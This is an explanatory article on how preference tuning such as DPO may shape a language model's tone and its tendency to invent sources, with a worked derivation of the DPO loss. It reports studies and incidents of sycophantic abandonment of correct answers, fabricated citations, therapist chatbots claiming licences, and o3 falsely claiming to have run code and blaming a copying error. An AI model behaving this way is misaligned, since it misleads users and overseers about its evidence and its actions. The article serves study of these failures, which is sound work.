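# Why preference-tuned language models can learn a professional tone and invent their sources

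## What are preference tuning, personas, mode collapse and hallucination?

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use it to make a model's answers more helpful and easier to read. A preference-tuned model can also take on the voice of an expert, such as a senior analyst or a doctor, and make up studies, references or credentials in that voice. Researchers have not settled how much of this comes from preference tuning and how much from the training before it. Nearly all the relevant controlled experiments use open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so their results may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

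### One model and its stages

Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, is convenient to follow because the Allen Institute for AI published its training data and a saved copy of the model from each training stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. Two shorter runs follow, one weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, the other towards long documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may answer it or write more questions.

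Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns the model into something like an assistant. Developers train it to reproduce example answers to prompts, about 2.15 million prompts in this case. Other language models wrote many of the answers.

Preference tuning comes next, on 259,922 preference pairs. Each pair consists of one prompt with a preferred (or "chosen") answer and a rejected one. For most of these pairs, no person read both answers and picked one. In about half, Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, wrote the chosen answer and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the rejected one, so the label depends only on which model wrote the answer. For most of the others, the choice was made by a judge model, which is a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. Ettinger and colleagues found that tuning gained little when both answers were good, so they deliberately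 increased the contrast by using weaker rejected answers.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model tries problems and a program checks the results, for instance by running the model's code against tests. A judge model scores answers in open-ended chat, because no program can check them.

### RLHF and DPO

There are several ways to train on preference pairs. An older one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps of RLHF before proposing a replacement. Developers sample two answers to each prompt from the SFT model and ask people which is better. They then train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer people picked. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement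 learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of answer pairs, without a reward model or, in its original form, newly generated answers. For each pair, it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring the change against a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning. The preference margin is how much more the tuned model favours the preferred answer than the reference model does, and training increases it. A setting called beta controls how close the tuned model stays to the reference model; a lower value allows more change.

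The formula compares the probabilities of whole answers and has no term for whether an answer is true. Truth can affect training only through the ranking, and only if the person or model ranking the answers checked for it. Early work on RLHF did not always try to check. Lambert recounts in *An Introduction to Character Training* that Anthropic's main RLHF paper of 2022 optimised for helpfulness and harmlessness, and that its authors said they expected other techniques to do better on honesty.

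DPO is still in use in 2026. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) applied it to two open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, this time after reinforcement learning rather than before it. For the smaller model they used an "online" variant, in which the model wrote twelve answers to each prompt, a judge model scored them, and the best and worst became the pair. To save time, the judge scored only helpfulness, because its scores for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following were highly correlated. That correlation could mean either that helpful answers are usually true or that the judge does not distinguish the two qualities. Scores on knowledge benchmarks rose over the whole preference stage, by 13.0 points for the smaller model and 2.3 for the larger, so preference tuning of this kind need not make a model worse at answering factual questions.

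OpenAI also offers DPO as a service. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used it to tune GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model, on just 438 preference pairs. It is harder to say how much the largest closed models depend on DPO, since their developers do not publish full training recipes.

### Manner, variety and truth

A persona is the consistent character, role and manner that a model's answers present. For example, a model might answer questions about tax, football and grief all in the voice of a patient family doctor. Developers often create personas on purpose. Anthropic made "character training" an explicit stage with its Claude 3 models in 2024, though according to Lambert there was still little public research on the practice by mid-2026.

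Mode collapse occurs when a model's answers concentrate on a few forms even though many would be acceptable. A collapsed model asked for a joke twenty times may tell the same joke nineteen times. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty for drifting is partly meant to prevent this.

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, such as the claim that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1931 (it opened in 1937). An invented source is a hallucination in which a model supports a claim with a study, reference, quotation or credential that does not exist. For example, a model that writes "in my fifteen years as a cardiologist" has invented a credential. Factual grounding is the degree to which real evidence supports a model's claims.

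Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 80% confidence, about eighty are correct. The model still makes mistakes, but its confidence can be used to estimate how many.

Persona, mode collapse and hallucination are easy to confuse, partly because a polished, repetitive answer with a fake citation has all three, but they need different checks. One can find a persona by comparing answers across many topics. Detecting mode collapse requires sampling many answers and looking at how much they vary. A hallucination does not show in the style, so one has to check the claim against the facts.

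Suppose four imaginary models are asked whether pasta needs longer to cook in the mountains. It does, because air pressure falls with height, so water boils at a lower temperature. Here is an invented answer from each model.

| Answer | The same model on other questions | What it has |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes. Water boils at a lower temperature up there, so give it a few more minutes." | Varied forms, no fixed character | None of the three |
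| "Three things change: the pressure drops, the boiling point drops, and the cooking time rises." | "Three things" nearly every time, no fixed character | Mode collapse |
| "Longer, chef. Thin air, cooler boil. Taste it before you drain it." | Always a brisk head cook, in fresh words | Persona |
| "Yes. Keller and Moser timed it in 2011, and penne took 38% longer at 2,500 metres." | Varied forms, no fixed character | Hallucination (an invented source) |

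The trial by Keller and Moser is invented, but the conclusion it supposedly supports is correct. A reader who checks only whether pasta takes longer will find nothing wrong, which is one reason invented sources go unnoticed. The head cook's answer contains nothing false. A model that talks like the head cook and also cites Keller and Moser combines an expert voice with invented support, but the table gives no reason to expect a model with one of these traits to have the other.

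Real models can also change their manner while keeping the substance. Lambert shows answers from five copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, each of which researchers had fine-tuned into a different character: sarcastic, caring, casual, protective or poetic. Asked where to buy steroids, all five refused, each in its own style. This example covers one prompt and a few shortened answers, so it shows little more than that the separation is possible.

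### Why should manner change what a model asserts?

An influential view, which Zhou and colleagues named the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023, implies that the separation should be normal. As *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) summarises it, a model learns what it knows during pretraining, and everything afterwards mainly teaches it the format and style in which to respond.

Some of Olmo's scores fit it reasonably well. During the DPO stage, the share of the 7B model's chat answers that a judge model preferred to those of a fixed rival rose from 21.8% to 43.3%. Its score on PopQA, a test of recall for mostly obscure facts, rose from 16.5% to 20.7%, then fell to 14.1% after reinforcement learning. On a sample of short factual questions from SimpleQA, the finished model got 3.3% right from memory and 79.2% with a search tool. A model of this size can evidently write like a competent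 assistant about many things it cannot recall. This gap leaves plenty of room for invention, but it existed before preference tuning, so it does not explain why tuning on manner should make a difference.

Preference pairs can be explicitly about style. The training set in *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (2026) pairs a preferred Socratic answer with a rejected verbose one. Such a pair doesn't appear to teach a model which facts to assert. If the superficial view were completely right, a model could learn the style from the pair and keep making the same claims as before.

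Preference tuning can make a model more likely to abandon correct answers under pressure, even when the preference data contains almost nothing on the subject. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly, then had a simulated user object to the answer in eleven different ways. Olmo 3 7B gave up its correct answer in 12% of cases after SFT and 32% after DPO. A search of the preference data found only 11 conversations in which the user corrects a fact, and in none of them does the preferred answer abandon a correct claim under pressure.

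The more telling test swapped the labels on the Qwen pairs. Training on these pairs alone gave a rate of 35% when the larger Qwen model's answers were the chosen ones, and 0.6% when they were the rejected ones. The larger model gives in to users far more often than the smaller one, and Blank and colleagues conclude that a faint trace of this runs through the whole dataset, although each pair looks neutral when read alone. The student model learned the difference between its two teachers, including this unintended part.

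DPO does not explain all behaviour of this sort. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users and adopt their beliefs) at every training stage of three open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In all nine comparisons, the SFT model had at least 92% of the preference-tuned model's score. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. When Olmo 3 7B faced increasingly forceful rebuttals on mathematical and medical questions, the rate at which it abandoned correct answers rose from 60.5% to 63.8%, a much smaller increase than Blank and colleagues found.

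The tests differ enough that the two results can both be right. Both studies found that another open model, Tülu 3 8B, became slightly less likely to abandon a correct answer after its original DPO stage. When Blank and colleagues regenerated its preference data with the large and small Qwen models, the rate at which it abandoned correct answers more than doubled. The choice of preference pairs seems to matter more than the use of DPO itself, at least in models of this size.

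Laubrock's own experiments also complicate the superficial view. He tested six open models before and after post-training (all the training that follows pretraining) on whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states could tell the texts apart well, but the models could not do so in their own answers, which post-training made worse on average. Post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged whether negated statements were true, correcting answers that several base models had got wrong. These results show that training can change what a model asserts even where the relevant information inside it stays largely intact. They are not evidence against DPO, because in the two models with a saved copy from each stage, the decline on the German texts arose during SFT.

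Giving in to a user is also different from making up a study, and none of these experiments measured invented sources. A preference pair in which the better answer merely sounds more professional contains no instruction to invent a trial by Keller and Moser. It is therefore puzzling that training on many thousands of such pairs would change what a model claims to be true.

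## What does the failure look like, and where has it been reported?

Suppose a company wants its support assistant to sound more professional. It collects pairs of answers, marks the more polished one in each pair as better, and tunes a model on them. The tuned model sounds as intended, but its answers cite reports that don't exist. To show that the tuning caused this, someone would have to count the invented sources before and after, because the model may have invented just as many before it was tuned.

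Companies tune models for tone, and OpenAI's fine-tuning documentation lists brand voice, professionalism and tone among the things DPO is good for. But no published first-hand report seems to count invented sources before and after a developer tuned a model to sound professional. Some experiments change a model's persona, and separate ones count what models invent. Most public incidents involve commercial models whose makers have published little about their training.

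### An experiment on persona

In *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models*, Lucia Malíčková tried to replace the obliging manner of ordinary assistants with a persona she calls Socratic, which answers excuses and complaints with short, probing questions. She trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen3 14B, all open models, first with SFT on 1,458 example conversations and then with DPO for a single pass over 440 preference pairs, with beta at 0.15. In both stages she used LoRA, a common method, to train a small set of added weights (less than 1% of the model's total) and left the original weights unchanged.

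The main test gave the Llama model 18 scenarios in seven languages, for a total of 126 prompts. It left out the larger Qwen model, which ran out of memory. Replies averaged about 95 words before DPO and 3.22 words afterwards. When a user writes "I am very tired", the tuned model replies "From what?", and when a user feels like a burden to everyone, it replies "Who and what?"

A few hundred preference pairs drastically changed the manner of an 8-billion-parameter model, but it is much less clear whether they produced the intended persona. Malíčková scores Socratic behaviour by the share of replies that end in a question mark, which was already 21.4% before DPO. After DPO, it ranged from 12% in crisis scenarios to 32% in scenarios about excuses. The simple average of her five categories is 21.6%, which suggests that DPO made the model terse but about as likely to ask questions as before. The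 comparison is rough because her definition of the later score varies within the paper. In a separate test with ten scenarios per language, six of the Spanish replies ended in a question and none of the Slovak ones did, although Slovak was the main language of the training data.

Counting question marks cannot detect a false claim, so "From what?" gets the same score as a question that cites a nonexistent trial. Three-word replies also leave no room for a reference. These preference pairs pushed the model towards brevity, whereas tuning for a professional voice would probably favour longer answers, which have more room for sources. Malíčková does not discuss hallucination or invented sources. She does not discuss mode collapse either, though the replies she prints look much alike. She does warn that the question rate is only a structural proxy, and that very short questions can come across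 as hostile to someone in distress. Her results contain no fake studies, but replies this short could hardly have contained any, so the results are not evidence that tuning for tone is safe.

### Counting invented citations at each training stage

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) measures invented sources directly but does not examine persona. It compares three open models at four stages of training: base, SFT, DPO and final release. Two are Tülu 3 models, which the Allen Institute for AI post-trained from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The third is the institute's own OLMo 2 13B.

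Each copy answered 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third of the questions were about well-known works, a third were about real works that hardly anyone cites, and a third were about things that do not exist, so any citation for them must be false. A program looked up the citations in databases of papers and court decisions, and a judge model with web access reviewed those the databases could not confirm.

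For the little-cited works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the finished ones. Most of the increase came with SFT. Across all the questions, the odds of a fabricated citation (the chance that an answer contains one divided by the chance that it does not) were 10.0 times the base model's after SFT, 17.1 times after DPO and 17.0 times in the finished models. The margins of error for the SFT and DPO figures overlap widely, so it is uncertain whether DPO added anything.

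Much of this happens because post-trained models cite more. The base version of OLMo 2 13B cited something in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 54.9% after SFT and 76.1% after DPO. Between SFT and DPO, the number of citations per answer rose by at least half in all three models. DPO could plausibly lead to more invented citations by increasing the number of references in each answer, even if the model is no more likely to fake any particular one. Naboulsi's study can't confirm this because it observes a sequence of released models and does not vary the training signal.

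The wording of the request also made a large difference. Without special instructions, 34.2% of the post-trained models' answers contained a fabricated citation. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the figure rose to 73.7%. When it asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, the figure was about 45%, so length explains only part of the rise. The three base models fabricated less when asked for citations, mostly because they stopped citing. For a fourth base model, Qwen2.5 72B, a later addition to the study, the figure rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, and Naboulsi has no explanation for the increase.

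Instruction-following could account for most of this. A model that has learned to do what users ask, and that cannot look anything up, will produce two citations on request even if it has to invent them. No prompt in the study gave the model a role or a professional voice, so users can evidently get fake references without assigning an expert persona.

The exact percentages may be inaccurate. The judge model was right about 48 of 60 sampled citations that it had labelled as fabricated, one person did all the human checking, and the judge became more likely to label citations as fabricated partway through the work. The gap between base and post-trained models is too large for these problems to explain.

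*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that Mistral 7B Instruct gave 1,615 confident wrong answers to 22,267 questions before ordinary DPO and 1,641 after it, or about one more for every 860 questions. The count covers factual errors in general and doesn't measure whether sources were invented.

### Invented credentials and invented actions

An expert voice can come from a character description as well as from training. Some services let users write a short description of a character for the model to play. In April 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that therapist characters that users had made with Meta's AI Studio on Instagram said they were licensed and gave licence numbers when asked. That June the Consumer Federation of America and other consumer and digital-rights groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission and state authorities to investigate Meta and Character.AI, which hosts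 chatbot characters, over such therapy characters. The Texas attorney general opened an investigation into both companies in August.

These complaints are allegations, and much of their content concerns what the companies knew and how they marketed their products. The claim to hold a therapist's licence is clearly false, since software cannot hold one, but it is much harder to establish what produced the claim. Meta launched AI Studio on Llama 3.1, and its published recipe for that model includes DPO. Character.AI has published no comparable account. In both cases, though, a character description that mentions a licensed therapist already supplies the credential, and the model only has to stay in character and add a licence number. These cases therefore look more like role-playing gone wrong than a side effect of tuning for tone.

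Models can also claim to have done things they did not do. In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 without giving it any tool for running code. The model often said it had run code anyway. In one conversation it said it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the results over. In another, a user asked for a large prime number, and the model supplied a number and described testing it. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying mistake.

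Like an imaginary study, an imaginary test run gives the reader a reason to trust the answer, and it is the kind of thing a competent programmer would mention. OpenAI says it trained o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning but has not published the details. Transluce suggested several possible causes, including rewards that depend only on whether the final answer is correct, but could not test them from outside the company. The model is now well out of date, so these conversations are useful for describing the behaviour but not for estimating how common it is today.

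### Court filings, consultancy reports and conference papers

Invented references do the most visible damage where other people rely on them. The best-known legal example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. The claimant's lawyers filed a brief that relied on nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT, with fabricated quotations and internal citations. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had replied that it was. Opposing counsel could not find the decisions. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

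Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, and by late 2025 it held several hundred. It includes only cases where somebody checked and a judge wrote about it, so it can't be used to calculate how often the failure occurs. Commercial legal research tools also hallucinate, even though they search a database of case law before they answer. They did so 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study that Naboulsi cites.

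Similar errors appeared in a report by the consultancy Deloitte, which the Australian government paid about A$440,000 to review its automated system of welfare penalties. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee, and it disclosed in a corrected version that its team had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The government department said the recommendations had not changed.

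Scientists also let invented citations through. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, audited papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It found over 100 hallucinated citations that had passed peer review, according to *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026). A survey cited in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) helps to explain this. Of the researchers surveyed, 87% said they always verify AI-generated citations, yet 42% copied reference entries without checking them, and 77% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly.

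Public knowledge of the models' training varies by case. OpenAI said when it launched ChatGPT that it had used RLHF, so the model behind the New York brief had been through preference tuning. OpenAI has not published a full training recipe for GPT-4o, and the models behind the conference papers are unknown. Nearly every commercial chatbot goes through some form of preference tuning, and there is no untuned version of the same product to compare it with, so knowing that a model was tuned explains very little. None of these cases shows that DPO caused the failure.

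### How often do current models invent references?

In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked two OpenAI models for short literature reviews on 42 topics, and found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were entirely fabricated. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, the fabricated references always paired a real journal with a made-up article title, so recognising the journal was no reason to trust the reference.

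Newer models still invent references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search and found fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4%. The five models released in 2026 gave a fabricated reference in 35.3% of their responses and got every bibliographic detail right in only 31.8%. The remaining responses got something wrong about a real paper or gave no reference. Within each developer's range, the smallest model produced the fewest verifiable references, while results for open and proprietary models overlapped.

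Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 Anthropic model since succeeded by newer ones, had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2%, but it answered only about half the time. If that rate is a share of all responses, including refusals, then roughly one in five of the references it gave was fabricated. Declining to answer is better for some purposes, and only two of the 26 models ever did so. But a model can score low by knowing more papers or by refusing more often, and a single percentage does not distinguish the two.

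Finding a real paper and describing it correctly were also separate skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5's references led to a real paper as often as Claude Opus 4.6's, but they named the correct authors less than half as often. When the models fabricated references, they generally invented new ones and rarely reused parts of fakes already in the literature, so a journal that checked submissions against a list of known fakes would probably catch few of them.

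The reported rate of hallucinated references depends heavily on how strictly a researcher counts. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercially available models for references in four fields and checked 69,557 of the references against three databases. Most of the models were smaller and cheaper than their developers' best. A program scored each reference from 0 to 100 for how well its title, authors and year matched a real record. For the headline rates, Naser counted every reference scoring below 80 as hallucinated, but also recalculated the rates with a cutoff of 65.

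| Model | Hallucinated, cutoff 80 | Hallucinated, cutoff 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

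The lower cutoff probably gives a better estimate of how many references are invented. References that scored between 65 and 79 made up 58.3% of those counted as hallucinated in Naser's headline rates. When another model searched the web for 75 of these, it classified 71 as real, though they were described inaccurately. Only 6.0% of the supposed hallucinations bore no resemblance to any indexed work. Most of the others were garbled versions of real titles, which can still make the papers hard to find. So the worst model in the table invents perhaps a quarter of its references, and the headline figure of more than half also includes inaccurate references to real papers.

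Some of the comparisons hold under either cutoff. GPT-5 mini did much better than the older GPT-4o mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did somewhat worse than Haiku 3.5, so a newer model is not always safer. At the stricter cutoff, the rate was 26.6% in AI and language processing and 50.1% in structural engineering, where the literature is largely behind paywalls. Every model also did worse when asked for recent work than when asked for a field's classics. This looks like the result of models inventing more sources on topics that their training text covered less.

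Naser also asked the same questions without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Naboulsi did find fabrication under neutral instructions, but the questions in that study ask for published work. Naser concludes that users bring about the problem by asking for sources. This may go too far, because this part of the study counted a passage as a citation only if it had at least two formal features, such as an author and year together with a journal name. It would have missed inventions in the running prose of a confident expert, such as "Keller and Moser timed it in 2011" or a claim to fifteen years as a cardiologist.

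Even when a paper exists, models often make errors in its citation. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) examined entries in BibTeX, a common format for reference lists, field by field. GPT-5 produced error-free entries 46.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 53.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 53.6%. Most of the errors were omissions. GPT-5 fabricated the most, at 2.2% of fields, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often left fields out. The 2.2% figure can't be compared with a rate of fabricated papers, because an entry has many fields and most of them can be right even when one, such as the volume number, is invented.

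Web search does not stop models from inventing references, though it should help because a model can look a paper up instead of recalling it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found invented references in commercial models with web access, including "deep research" agents, which search many pages and then write a long report.

Learning to search may even have led models to invent more references when they later have to work without it. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models from 2025 with their 2026 successors on research-level mathematics, all without internet access. The newer models cited far more. The number of fake citations per answer rose in all four pairs of models, and several-fold in three of them, although the proportion of citations that were fake did not always rise.

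*ResearchMath-14K* suggests that models may invent sources because they were trained with search tools. Developers now often reward models during this training for backing up claims with retrieved sources, so a model learns that an authoritative answer contains papers and links. Without the tools, it still produces them and makes up what it would normally have looked up. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require two copies of the same model, one trained with search tools and one without. The conjecture concerns reinforcement learning, not DPO, but both may reward the appearance of a well-sourced answer, which the model can reproduce when it has no sources.

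## What does the DPO objective teach a model?

DPO trains a model to match a set of preference rankings, and its formula has no term for whether an answer is true. If a chosen answer cites an invented study, training can therefore make that citation more likely, just as it can make a polite opening more likely.

### From a preference to a loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of converting scores into the chance that one item beats another. Suppose every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y). Write y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one. The chance that a rater prefers y⁺ is then

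P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = exp(r(x, y⁺)) / (exp(r(x, y⁺)) + exp(r(x, y⁻))) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The reward stands for whatever influenced the rater, which may be accuracy, tone or both.

The derivation also needs the quantity that RLHF maximises. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π₀(y | x) for the probability under the reference model. RLHF looks for the model with the highest value of

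average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

where the average runs over the prompts and the answers the model writes to them. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over those same answers. It measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, and beta (β) sets the price of moving.

This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible model, q, is

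q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Rearranging gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(q(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this expression into the RLHF objective gives β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, q) for each prompt. The first term does not depend on the model being trained. KL is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the objective is highest when π = q.

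Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels out. Rafailov and colleagues then put the model in training in place of q and adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ(β × m)

m = (log π(y⁺ | x) − log π₀(y⁺ | x)) − (log π(y⁻ | x) − log π₀(y⁻ | x))

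Here m is the preference margin, and training minimises the average loss over all pairs. The logarithms are natural, so m is measured in nats. A gain of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.72.

The reward has disappeared from the final formula, so training uses only the labels and not the reasons behind them.

### The gradient and its weighting term

Training changes the model's parameters in small steps. For one pair, each step is proportional to

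β × σ(−β × m) × (∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x))

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which a change to the parameters raises the log probability of y fastest. Each step therefore pushes towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one.

The weighting term, σ(−β × m), determines how strongly each pair affects the update. It is 0.5 at the start, when the margin, m, is zero. With beta at 0.1, it falls to 0.27 at a margin of 10 nats and to 0.007 at 50 nats, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly have little effect on training. At a margin of −10 nats, it rises to 0.73. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make a model's text degenerate.

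The DPO paper describes a training pair's weight as higher when the model's reward estimate is "wrong", which here means only that the estimate disagrees with the label. Suppose the chosen answer cites a fake study and the rejected one is honest. If training on other pairs has made the model more inclined to give the honest answer, this pair pushes it harder toward the answer with the fake study.

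Under this formula, a lower beta allows more change because the weighting term shrinks more slowly. The term drops to 0.01 after a gain of 4.6 nats when beta is 1, but only after a gain of 46 nats when beta is 0.1.

### One pair, worked through

For the earlier question of whether pasta needs longer to cook in the mountains, the chosen answer is "Cooking times increase with altitude. Keller and Moser's controlled trial of 2011 recorded a 38% increase for penne at 2,500 metres." The rejected answer is "Yes, a bit longer, because water boils at a lower temperature up there. I don't know of a study that measured how much." As before, Keller and Moser are invented.

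At the start of training, the tuned model and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If the margin grows by 10 nats with beta at 0.1, the loss falls to −log σ(1), or 0.313. An answer's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so we can split the chosen answer into its citation and its tone words (here, everything else) and see how each could contribute to the margin. The middle columns of the table give changes in log probability, in nats.

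| What changes | Tone words | Citation | Rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Tone words become likelier | +10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.313 |
| Citation becomes likelier | 0 | +10 | 0 | 10 | 0.313 |
| Both become likelier | +5 | +5 | 0 | 10 | 0.313 |
| Rejected answer becomes less likely | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 0.313 |
| Both answers become less likely | −5 | −5 | −20 | 10 | 0.313 |

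The loss is the same in the last five rows. It would also be the same if Keller and Moser had run a trial, because no term in it depends on that. A famous real study would have no advantage either. The reference model would give its name a higher probability, but the formula subtracts that probability and counts only the change.

Training lowers the probability of the rejected answer, even though that answer is honest about the evidence. One pair like this would have little effect, but several hundred could plausibly teach a model to avoid admitting that it knows of no study.

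### How a model learns where a citation goes

DPO's weighting term applies equally to the whole chosen answer, regardless of which part led the rater to prefer it. The rater may have liked the crisp first sentence and ignored the citation, but both get the same weight.

At the output layer, the push on a token's score does vary, because it is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. A word with a probability of 95% gets a factor of 0.05, while a surname with a probability of 0.1% gets 0.999. An invented name usually has a low probability, so the pair pushes hard on it even though nobody verified it.

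How training changes the model's answers to new questions depends on what the pairs have in common. Suppose that, besides the pasta pair, there are two pairs whose chosen answers also cite invented studies. The answer about red wine stains cites Ortega's 2014 laboratory tests, and the one about houseplants cites Lindqvist's 2008 greenhouse study. Each surname fits only one question, but all three answers make a claim and then give a surname, a year and a precise result. The pushes towards this shared pattern add up, while those towards the individual names mostly do not.

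The preference pairs taught the model to put a study after a claim, but they did not supply one about bread dough. When someone asks about bread dough, the model cites whatever pretraining makes plausible, which may be a real paper if it memorized one and an invented paper if it did not. This is only an inference from the formula, but it would help explain why citations per answer rose between SFT and DPO in Naboulsi's three models.

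A model could learn something about truth if the two answers in each pair differed only in accuracy. For example, both could have the same tone and a citation in the same place, with a real study in the chosen answer and a fake one in the rejected answer. Their effects on the model's style would then largely cancel, and training would mainly affect which study the model cites. When pairs are chosen for professional tone, the answers differ in style, and any difference in accuracy is left to chance.

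### Why the chosen answer can become less likely

In the last row of the table, the chosen answer becomes less probable but the loss still falls. This happens in practice, and *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named it likelihood displacement, meaning that the average log probability of the preferred answers falls while training reduces the loss. That probability has to go to other answers. The paper calls the displacement benign if those answers are as good as the preferred one and catastrophic if they are much worse.

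The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, each measured relative to a reference model. It includes no other answers, so it doesn't directly control their probabilities. In RLHF, by contrast, the KL penalty applies to answers that the model writes during training.

An example with invented numbers shows how displacement works. At each step, a language model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers called its hidden state. Each token also has a list of numbers, and its score is the inner product of the two lists (multiply the matching entries and add the results). Suppose each list has two entries, and the tokens' lists are (−1, 1) for "No", (−1.5, 0) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes". If "No" is the preferred response in a training pair and "Never" is the rejected one, DPO pushes the hidden state in the direction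 of "No" minus "Never", which is (0.5, 1).

Moving the state by that amount raises the score of "No" by 0.5 and lowers that of "Never" by 0.75, as intended, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 1.5. If the probabilities began at 85% for "No", 10% for "Yes" and 5% for "Never", they end at about 75%, 24% and 1%. The loss falls because "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", yet the model is also more likely than before to answer "Yes". This happens because "No" and "Never" share most of their negative meaning, and subtracting one from the other removes it.

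Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They used DPO to train three open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement and took a one-token answer. The probability of the preferred token fell by 0.21 to 0.96. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. Other cases were harmless, such as when Llama 3 8B lost nearly all its probability for "Yes" but much of it went to variants such as lower-case "yes".

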